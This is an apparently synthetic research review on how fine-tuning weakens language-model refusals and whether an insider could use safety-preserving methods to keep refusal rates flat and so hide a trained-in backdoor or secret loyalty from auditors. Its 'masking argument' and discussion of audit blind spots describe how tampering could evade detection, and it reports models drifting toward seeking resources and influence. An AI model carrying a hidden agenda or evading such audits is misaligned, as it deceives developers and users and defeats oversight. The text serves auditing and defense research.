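# Safety-preserving fine-tuning and the masking of refusal drift

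## Refusal drift and why it might reveal tampering

Safety-preserving fine-tuning methods train a language model on a new task while preserving its safety behavior, above all its refusal of harmful requests. Developers need these methods because further training tends to weaken that behavior, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. For people who check models for tampering, an unexplained fall in refusals could therefore be a sign of unrecorded training. That sign would disappear if the person who secretly altered the model also used these methods to keep its refusals steady.

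### How a model comes to refuse, and how fine-tuning changes it

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that developers set in two broad stages. First, training on a huge body of text produces a text predictor that will continue a dangerous question as readily as an innocent one. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant, using demonstrations of good answers and human or automated preferences between answers, and produces most of the model's refusals.

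Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A company might fine-tune an assistant on its own support conversations, for example. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the usual objective as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the original weights and Δθ for the update, the change fine-tuning makes to them. Each of the m training examples consists of a system prompt s (standing instructions), a user's message u and a target answer a. Training chooses Δθ to make the target answers more probable. No term in the sum concerns refusals, so an update that fits the examples well can have any effect on how the model responds to other requests.

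Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA in place of W. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

An evaluator measures a model's refusal rate by giving it a fixed set of harmful requests and counting the share it declines. Refusal drift is a change in that rate after fine-tuning, usually a fall. Many papers report a related measure, the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer. A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean an equal rise in unsafe answers, because a model can comply without saying anything dangerous. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares the two measures in models fine-tuned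 on everyday instructions and finds that this happened often.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues studied deliberate misuse of fine-tuning, but they also tested fine-tuning with no harmful intent. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. To test the models, they collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5. They used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, so it could not account for any change.

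After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and that of Llama-2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the rates somewhat less, from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. Safety degraded more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Training on openly harmful examples had a far larger effect, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to about 90%. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, but they did not test these explanations against each other.

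Both models are long out of date, and the experiment counted harmful answers rather than refusals. Studies of newer models mostly find an effect in the same direction but differ on its size. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses after LoRA training on only school math problems. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found comparatively modest losses from ordinary harmless data. They also point out that content filters flag some examples in datasets that earlier researchers had treated as benign.

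### Why refusals are fragile, and why they come back

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why refusals are lost and why they return easily. On this account, a model learns internal representations of harmful content during pretraining, and post-training adds a route from those representations to a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning disturbs the route but leaves the representations largely intact.

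The researchers fine-tuned two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 100 or 5,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. Another language model judged the models' answers to a standard set of harmful prompts.

| Share of unsafe answers (Guo and colleagues) | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
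| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection against full fine-tuning. Two Llama variants that started with no unsafe answers gave them 59.6% and 85.7% of the time after training on 100 examples. The training method made a large difference. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the standard Llama model slightly safer, and the damage appeared only with more data. Full fine-tuning also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by nearly 14 points, which suggests the training was rather heavy-handed. The 75% figure is therefore probably closer to a bad case than to a typical one. Such differences may also explain part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues.

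To find where the damage lay, Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in each block of weights. For each harmful prompt, they computed the gradient g, which measures how the log-probability of a refusal changes with each weight in the block. Averaging gg<sup>T</sup> over 100 prompts gives the empirical Fisher information matrix. Its largest eigenvalue, which they call sharpness, measures how strongly a refusal can react to a small weight change in the most sensitive direction. For comparison, they repeated the measurement with correct answers to science questions.

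Sensitivity was much more concentrated for refusals than for science questions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals, against 27% for science questions. Safety training had lowered the sharpness of refusals roughly a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it rose 11.2-fold in one component of the last layer, while the figure for science questions rose 1.2-fold. Refusals had become easy to disturb through a narrow path near the output, and general knowledge had no comparable weak spot.

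Guo and colleagues examined the model's internal activity just before it began answering a harmful prompt. They decoded each layer's state as if it were the final layer's, and compared the scores of the strongest refusal word and the strongest compliant word. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. They then copied activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the original margin in favor of refusal.

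That last number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the state after the final layer almost determines the next word, so transplanting it should transfer the behavior almost automatically. The smaller effect of transplants at earlier layers is more informative, and it fits a disturbance in the later layers.

The strongest evidence that fine-tuned models still recognize harm is how easily refusals return. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. Starting the reply with an apology, without changing the weights, cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama variant and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. An apology contains no information about what is harmful, so the model must have kept that knowledge. *DataShield* (2026) uses a different approach and similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more compliant overall without impairing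 its perception of harm.

There are competing explanations for the collapse. An older one is that particular training examples produce gradients that conflict with safety-relevant weights. Guo and colleagues selected the Alpaca examples with the least conflict and still got unsafe answers more than half the time, so conflict cannot be necessary for the collapse. Wang and colleagues focus instead on what the examples train the model to do. If the model would at first refuse a harmless request and training rewards an answer, it may learn a general tendency to answer where it used to refuse. This could be true alongside the routing account, since it describes what the model learns, while the routing account describes where in the network the change occurs. Neither account has been tested much on frontier models. Guo and colleagues studied two mid-sized model families, mainly in English, and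 say that much larger models may behave differently.

### Hidden agendas and secret loyalties

Tampering here means changing a model in ways the developer has not authorized or does not know about. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls a model's freedom from such changes "integrity." Tampering may produce a hidden agenda, an aim that someone deliberately trains into a model and conceals from its developer and users. A secret loyalty is a hidden agenda that serves a particular person or organization, called the principal, such as a foreign state or an executive of the company that built the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, distinguishes secret loyalty from open loyalty. If a developer instructs a model in published guidelines to favor the developer, outsiders can at least see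 the instruction and object to it.

A secret loyalty also differs from an ordinary backdoor, in which the attacker chooses in advance both a trigger, such as a code phrase or a date, and the action it sets off. A model with a broad secret loyalty would have to recognize for itself when and how it could help the principal. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, treat backdoors and broad loyalties as ends of a spectrum. They built the first model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw for study, that fall between the two. These models favored one politician under narrow conditions and otherwise behaved as ordinary assistants. Banerjee and Aarne regard broad loyalties as the most sophisticated form of subversion, while crude political bias is comparatively easy to catch with standard tests.

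Nobody designs accidental misalignment or chooses a principal for it to serve. In emergent misalignment, for instance, training on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behavior across many unrelated subjects. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish accidental misalignment from a secret loyalty. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty as defined here.

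The most relevant threat for the masking question is an insider, someone with authorized access to a developer's training data, code or weights. Banerjee and Aarne list insiders among the main threats, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk.

### The masking argument

An insider who fine-tunes a hidden agenda into a model changes its weights, as any fine-tuning does. If a hundred innocent examples can weaken refusals, training toward a hidden agenda might do so too, even when the agenda has nothing to do with harmful requests. An auditor who compared the model with its previous version would then see a drop in the refusal rate that no documented training explained.

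Evidence that tampering leaves side effects of this kind is mixed. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models, as well as clean models on the same data without the poisoned examples. The backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed from the clean models' scores by up to 10%. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the scores, while those that changed the model's tone raised them. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) looked for similar drift on four safety and factuality tests and found nothing that reliably separated their backdoored models from clean ones.

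Even a clear drift would not identify its cause, though a fall in refusals can justify an investigation. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which presents a method for comparing a fine-tuned model with its original, acknowledges that changes from poisoned data are hard to distinguish from those from harmless fine-tuning.

Masking means keeping the refusal rate flat so that not even this prompt for an investigation appears. The argument that an insider could do it has four premises:

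1. Tampering by fine-tuning tends to move refusals.
2. Known methods can hold refusals steady during fine-tuning.
3. Those methods leave the hidden agenda in place.
4. An insider could apply them without arousing suspicion.

If all four hold, a flat refusal rate is weak evidence that a model is untouched. The following sections test each of them.

The first premise, unlike the others, is the reason to watch for refusal drift. If it is false, and a hidden agenda usually leaves refusals unchanged, the insider has nothing to mask, and a flat refusal rate is still weak evidence because tampering would rarely change it. If the first premise is true but any of the other three fails, a flat rate regains some value as evidence, because a tampered model would tend to show a drop in refusals, lose its agenda or draw attention to the person altering it.

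The findings of Guo and colleagues make the second premise plausible, since so little was needed to restore refusals. They also give a reason to take the third seriously. If refusals depend on a narrow path near the output, protecting that path might leave the rest of the model mostly unchanged, including any hidden agenda. This remains a conjecture, because none of their models had a hidden agenda. As for the fourth, a careful developer would want any fine-tuning run to keep refusals steady.

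## What an unchanged refusal rate can and cannot show

The masking argument relies on a single measurement, the refusal rate. An unchanged rate is stronger or weaker evidence depending on what evaluators count as a refusal, which requests they test, how much the rate varies by chance, and how often fine-tuning that isn't meant to mask drift changes it.

### Scoring refusals

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to detect a refusal. An evaluator can search each answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot," run a small model trained to recognize refusals, or prompt a general-purpose language model to classify the answer using written criteria.

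Phrase matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but it misses refusals in unexpected wording. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tested a small Brazilian Portuguese model on 218 harmful prompts. Their automatic check found refusals in 97.2% of the answers, leaving six apparent failures. They read those six and found that four were refusals in other words and only one gave harmful help. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, so a fall in phrase-matched refusals may mean only that the model now words its refusals differently. Phrase matching can also mistake compliance for refusal when a model opens with a disclaimer and then supplies what the user asked for. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts such an answer as compliance and uses a judging model partly for that reason.

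Using models to judge refusals also causes problems. In Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025), two judging models labelled answers as refusing, partly complying or complying, and agreed on 89.1% of the labels. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, sometimes produce no final answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) do not count a missing answer as a refusal. They also score the visible reasoning, because a model can give harmful help there and then decline. Judging models can also refuse to score answers. Menezes and colleagues found that theirs would not score any answer to two of the six safety prompts in one benchmark, and that those prompts had silently dropped out of the averages in eight earlier sets of results.

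A safety classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, instead checks whether the answer contains material from a list of hazard categories. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, ran seven safety scorers on about 563,000 pairs of prompts and answers. The scorers agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement was systematic, between scorers that grade compliance and classifiers that look for categories of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares six judging models on about 350 prompts and finds that the amount of disagreement also varies with the safety criterion.

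An auditor can reduce the effect of a scorer's biases by using the same scorer before and after fine-tuning. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that these biases cancel in such a comparison if they stay the same. But they may change, because fine-tuning can change the kind of answer being scored. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with single letters, and Llama Guard marked many of those letters as unsafe.

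### Failing to refuse and doing harm

A model that complies with a harmful request may still fail to produce anything dangerous. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 models to design toxic proteins and screened the results computationally. Across the ten models that never refused, the share of answers flagged as plausibly dangerous ranged from 0% to 24.4%, largely because some of the models lacked the skill to produce a realistic protein.

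Compliance and harmfulness can move in opposite directions. For the smallest model in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, the share of harmful answers fell over five passes of training while compliance rose overall. An unchanged refusal rate therefore does not guarantee an unchanged level of harm. If a model declines 98% of requests both before and after fine-tuning, its answers to the other 2% could have gone from vague to detailed. *TamperBench* (2026), a suite for testing how well models withstand tampering, grades the harmfulness of the answers instead. It also excludes attacks that lower the model's score on a general ability test by more than a tenth, so that a model too damaged to be useful does not count as dangerous.

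### What the test prompts leave out

Researchers draw most refusal tests from a handful of public collections.

| Test set | Harmful prompts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 risk categories |
| BeaverTails-Eval | 700 | 14 risk categories |
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 11 categories of prohibited use |
| XSTest | 200 | paired with 250 harmless prompts that look harmful |

Qi and colleagues assembled the HEx-PHI set for the experiments described earlier. XSTest's harmless prompts measure over-refusal, which means declining requests that only sound dangerous. Two other widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, supplied the 876 distinct prompts in Larsen's study.

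The choice among these sets can reverse a conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports that a Llama model fine-tuned on school math gave fewer harmful answers than the original on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of clearly malicious prompts from BeaverTails. An auditor who sees no drift on one set therefore cannot assume there would be none on another.

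For detecting hidden agendas, the larger gap is that all these prompt sets contain only requests a model should decline. A secret loyalty would appear in responses to requests a model should answer, such as a comparison of two suppliers or a summary of a politician's record. A model can refuse every request for bomb-making instructions, and so have a perfect refusal rate, while still giving slanted advice on everything else.

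Kaplan's experiments illustrate how a test can miss changes in behavior outside what it measures. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned a model on subtly harmful advice and tested seven aspects of its behavior. The overall score did not change, although the model had shifted clearly on two of the seven, including its readiness to seek more resources and influence for itself. In the main experiment, a model whose training data were three-quarters harmful looked normal on questions about self-interest when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the approved answer 30 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. Conditional misalignment appears only when a prompt contains cues resembling the training data, so a test set without those cues would also miss it.

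### How far the rate moves by chance

Suppose a model refuses 196 of 200 prompts, a rate of 98%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from all those the evaluator might have used. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the measured rate and the rate on an unlimited supply of prompts, is then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{200}} \approx 0.0099$$

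or about one percentage point. A comparison of two independent runs includes the error of both, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 1.4 points. By the usual 95% standard, the gap must exceed 1.96 times that, or 2.7 points, before it means much. An unchanged model would show a gap that wide about once in twenty comparisons. Proving a fall takes slightly more, because the error grows as the rate moves away from 100%. If the first run came out at 98%, the second would have to be down to about 94%.

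This formula works badly near 100%, where the refusal rates of well-trained models usually fall. If a model refuses all 200 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true rate is still uncertain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that intervals based on this formula are too narrow for small tests, and recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson (1927) interval instead. For 200 refusals out of 200, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 98.1% to 100%. For the 97.2% that Menezes and colleagues measured on 218 prompts, it runs from 94.1% to 98.7%.

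An auditor does better by giving both versions of the model the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for both versions, and that shared difficulty drops out of the difference. In Miller's notation,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

where s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub> are the two versions' scores on each prompt. The more closely the scores track each other, the smaller the error.

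Suppose the original model refuses 196 of the 200 prompts and the fine-tuned one refuses 190. If the two models were tested on independent sets of prompts, this three-point fall could be due to chance. Now suppose both models get the same prompts, and the only change is that six go from refusal to compliance. If fine-tuning had no real effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or about 3%, so the same fall now counts as evidence of an effect. If eight prompts had switched to compliance and two to refusal, the net fall would still be six, but the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 11%. This calculation is an exact form of McNemar's test, which Menezes and colleagues used to compare models.

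Comparing refusals prompt by prompt can also reveal a change when the overall rate is flat. Menezes and colleagues found that their model and a competitor each wrongly refused 17 of 184 harmless requests, but had no refused request in common. An insider who restored a model's overall refusal rate might leave it refusing different prompts than before, though nobody appears to have tested this.

A changed answer to a single prompt may not be the result of fine-tuning, because an unchanged model's answers also vary between runs. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen tested four models with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and found that between 18% and 28% of harmful prompts received different labels on different runs. Even at temperature zero, where the choice of word should be fixed, 5% to 12% of prompts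 received different labels, partly because of small numerical differences in the hardware and partly because of the judge. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from sampling answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimated that, on a coding test with 164 questions, matching questions and averaging answers together reduced the gap two models needed for statistical significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging answers doesn't reduce the randomness in training, though. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small model fine-tuned twice on the same data with the same settings had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one random seed and 0.82 with another.

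Kaplan recommends that auditors who report a "flat" refusal rate also report how large a change their results can't rule out. If two independent runs of 200 prompts both give a rate of 98%, the standard 90% interval for the difference extends about 2.3 points either way, so a real fall of two points remains possible. Smaller tests can miss much larger changes. Kaplan's own set of 35 HarmBench questions could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points.

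### How drift changes the chance of tampering

Even a perfectly measured rate needs interpretation, because honest fine-tuning also weakens refusals. Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference:

$$\frac{P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{tampered})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{tampered})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{clean})}$$

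The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often tampered and clean models produce the result. If they produce it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the auditor learns nothing about whether the model was tampered with.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose someone has tampered with 100 of 10,000 fine-tuned models (1%), and the other 9,900 are clean. Refusals drift in 30% of clean runs and in 80% of tampered runs where nobody masks the drift. Tampered runs with masking drift exactly as often as clean ones. The lower half of the table instead assumes that honest teams preserve safety by default, so only 5% of clean runs drift.

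| Clean runs that drift | Tampered runs | Result | Tampered models | Clean models | Chance of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | unmasked | drift | 80 | 2,970 | 2.6% |
| 30% | unmasked | flat | 20 | 6,930 | 0.3% |
| 30% | masked | drift | 30 | 2,970 | 1% |
| 30% | masked | flat | 70 | 6,930 | 1% |
| 5% | unmasked | drift | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| 5% | unmasked | flat | 20 | 9,405 | 0.2% |
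| 5% | masked | drift | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| 5% | masked | flat | 95 | 9,405 | 1% |

If clean runs often drift, drift is weak evidence of tampering, even by a careless insider. It raises the chance of tampering only from 1% to 2.6%, because honest accidents far outnumber cases of tampering. If clean runs rarely drift, drift raises the chance to about 14%, which would justify a serious investigation. With masking, neither drift nor an unchanged refusal rate is evidence about tampering, however often clean runs drift.

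The real frequencies are unknown. Guo and colleagues saw refusals collapse even with randomly chosen harmless examples, so drift in clean runs may be common. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks and found that training with larger steps damaged safety more but generally improved task performance, which gives honest teams a reason to do it. In the same study, well-chosen safety examples cut one model's average rate of unsafe responses to 13.7%, compared with 59.2% for randomly chosen ones. Honest teams could therefore probably make drift much rarer, although the 5% figure is a guess. The 80% figure for tampered runs has the least support, because the studies of backdoored models described earlier disagree about whether such side effects appear.

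### The asymmetry between drift and no drift

An auditor does not know whether an insider would use masking. Suppose half of the tampered runs are masked and 5% of clean runs drift. A flat refusal rate then lowers the total chance of tampering from 1% to 0.6%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the unmasked half, while the chance of masked tampering stays at 0.5%.

Drift in the refusal rate and a flat rate are therefore unequal as evidence about tampering. The strength of drift as evidence depends mainly on how rarely honest teams' models drift, so a developer can increase it by making clean runs more stable and documenting them well. A flat rate is informative only to the extent that a tampered model would have drifted, which the insider the auditor is trying to catch can partly control. That insider has good reason to prevent drift and ordinarily none to cause it. Testing more prompts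 doesn't solve this, because it only confirms more precisely that the rate is flat.

An insider could also suppress drift too well, making it rarer than in clean runs. If 30% of clean runs drifted but only 5% of masked ones did, an unchanged refusal rate would raise the chance of tampering from 1% to about 1.4%. That difference is too small to act on, and it would vanish if honest teams adopted the same methods. Drift would then be more informative when it occurred, but an insider who followed the developer's standard procedure might mask the tampering without any extra step.

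## Mixing in safety examples and penalizing departures from the original model

The second premise of the masking argument is that known methods can hold refusals steady during fine-tuning. In the simplest of these methods, developers mix examples of refusals into the training data or add a term to the training objective that penalizes moving away from the original model.

Mixing in safety examples and penalizing departures from the original model are both ordinary good practice. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) encouraged developers to add safety examples to their own training data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes penalizing divergence from a reference model as a standard way to constrain updates. Finding either method in a training script therefore gives an auditor no evidence of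 anyone's intent.

### Mixing refusals into the training data

The fine-tuning objective given earlier has no term for refusals. Mixing adds one:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(u,a)\in D_{\text{task}}} \log p(a \mid u;\theta)\; -\; w\sum_{(h,r)\in D_{\text{safe}}} \log p(r \mid h;\theta)$$

The first sum rewards the target answers a to task prompts u, and the second rewards refusals r to harmful prompts h. Setting w = 1 is the same as pooling the two datasets, and a larger w is like repeating each safety example. An update that fits the task but destroys refusals scores badly on the second sum, at least for the prompts in D<sub>safe</sub>.

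In the best-known early test, in 2023, Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a mixture of 20,000 Alpaca instructions and between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions paired with safe answers. With no safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples substantially reduced harmful answers without lowering scores on general benchmarks. None of the three models had been post-trained beforehand, so they had no refusals to preserve. The experiment therefore showed that a few hundred safety examples can create refusals, but it did not test whether they can protect existing ones.

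It also showed two weaknesses of mixing. With 2,000 safety examples, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, including one about where to shoot a photo. The protection also depended on phrasing. Models trained to decline harmful questions ("How do I...?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") more often than those trained to decline harmful instructions.

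Safety datasets also vary a lot in quality. In the experiments on seven ordinary tasks described earlier, Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every hundred task examples, from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. They picked the examples either at random or with their own selection method, DataRx. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
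|---|---|---|---|
| Task data only | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| With random BeaverTails examples | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| With selected BeaverTails examples | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| With random Aegis examples | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| With selected Aegis examples | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random BeaverTails examples made all three models less safe than adding no safety data. A likely reason is that many answers in the dataset aren't refusals. One example answers a question about slipping an insect into someone's food with friendly advice, although the model being trained already declined that question. Training on such examples would teach it to comply. Aegis was better, but it also contained poor examples. Choosing its longest answers, a technique that helps with ordinary instruction training, raised Llama's unsafe share to 53.7%.

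DataRx looks for clear refusals of requests that the model doesn't yet refuse. It scores a prompt and answer d by comparing the model's internal states with those for known refusals and known harmful answers:

$$s(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\left[\cos(h_l(d), r_l) - \cos(h_l(d), c_l)\right]$$

Here h<sub>l</sub>(d) is the state at layer l after the model has processed d, r<sub>l</sub> and c<sub>l</sub> are the average states for refusals and for harmful answers, and N is the number of layers. The method computes the score once with the dataset's answer and once with the model's own, and keeps the examples with the largest gap between the two scores. Zhang and colleagues support the idea with a cruder test, in which they split harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it did not, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training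 on the prompts the model did not yet refuse gave safer results than training on those it did.

Adding more safety data did not reliably help either. In models fine-tuned on school math, a larger share of BeaverTails examples made safety worse. A small amount of Aegis data cut unsafe answers sharply, but adding more sometimes raised them again, perhaps because the model overfitted to a narrow range of risks. Where safety improved, over-refusal on XSTest generally rose too.

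These results support the second premise only in part. With the better dataset of safety examples, all three models gave a smaller share of unsafe answers than after ordinary fine-tuning, but Mistral's share was still 30%. The results also complicate the auditor's baseline, because an honest team that mixes in a poor dataset can cause more drift than a team that takes no precautions.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

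Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, repeated the 2023 experiment on newer models, using 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Two of their three models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

Their explanation starts from the effect of a single training step. Training on prompt x with answer y also changes the probability of y for any other prompt x′, roughly in proportion to a similarity K:

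$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

K is large when the model's outputs for two prompts depend on the same weights in similar ways. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes throughout training. Training the model to refuse one therefore also made it more likely to refuse the other.

The same mechanism determines how well mixing in safety examples protects against harmful prompts outside the training set. Refusals extend to a new request only as far as the model treats it like the ones in the data. Protection that generalizes therefore tends to cause some over-refusal, unless the model learns to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Lu and colleagues added an earlier training stage to teach this distinction.

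An auditor might first look for over-refusal as a side effect, and counting refusals may not be the most sensitive way to find it. During the early and middle parts of training, one of Lu and colleagues' models had about a 10% probability of refusing a request to describe how hurricanes form. Someone with access to intermediate versions of a model could measure such probabilities even if the model never refused.

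A model with a normal over-refusal rate may still have been trained with safety examples mixed in. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split typical safety answers into a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't...") and the explanation that follows it. Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained on the explanations alone, compared with 39% when trained on both parts. It complied with 2% of one set of harmful prompts either way. On another set, it complied with 6% when trained on the explanations alone and 2% when trained on both parts. Such a model can refuse by explaining the danger without using a stock phrase, so a phrase-matching scorer can miss the refusal.

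### The KL penalty

Instead of supplying refusals to imitate, a developer can penalize the model for changing its predictions:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{v} p_{\theta_0}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\theta_0}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

The original model has weights θ<sub>0</sub>, and v runs over every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Suppose the original model, at the start of an answer to a harmful request, gives a 90% probability to a word that begins a refusal and 10% to one that begins a helpful answer. If fine-tuning moves these to 50% each, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If fine-tuning reverses the original probabilities, the divergence is about 1.76. Some papers put the new model first. The order here gives the most weight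 to words that were likely under the original model but aren't under the new one, such as the opening of a refusal.

The coefficient λ controls how strongly training favors staying close to the original model over learning the task. When λ is zero, the formula describes ordinary fine-tuning. As λ grows, the best update moves toward leaving the model unchanged on the prompts the penalty covers.

How much the penalty interferes with learning depends on the task. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, computed the penalty on the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on algebra problems in which the operator symbols had swapped meanings. After plain fine-tuning, it answered 30% to 38% correctly, depending on the difficulty. With the penalty, it scored 0% to 1%, the same as before training. The penalty did no harm when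 the symbols kept their usual meanings, or on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Swapped arithmetic requires answers to which the original model assigns almost no probability, and the penalty discourages such answers. The Faroese task may have required new knowledge without contradicting as much of what the model already did.

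Yanagisawa and colleagues varied λ over five orders of magnitude in a study of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through seemingly unrelated training data. Their teachers had a favorite animal but wrote math solutions that never mentioned it. As the researchers weakened a strong penalty, the students' math accuracy recovered first and began to level off while their unwanted preference for the animal was still growing. A moderate penalty could therefore preserve most of the math accuracy and suppress most of the preference.

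A penalty that was strong early and then faded worked better than one applied late. Across five models, the fading penalty cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. The average gain in math accuracy fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2, though Llama 3 8B lost 7.3 points. A penalty computed on all the training data can thus suppress changes that the developer never set out to prevent.

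### The prompts decide what is protected

KL compares two models on particular prompts, so the penalty needs a list of them. Kaczér and colleagues used the task data. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses separate safety data instead:
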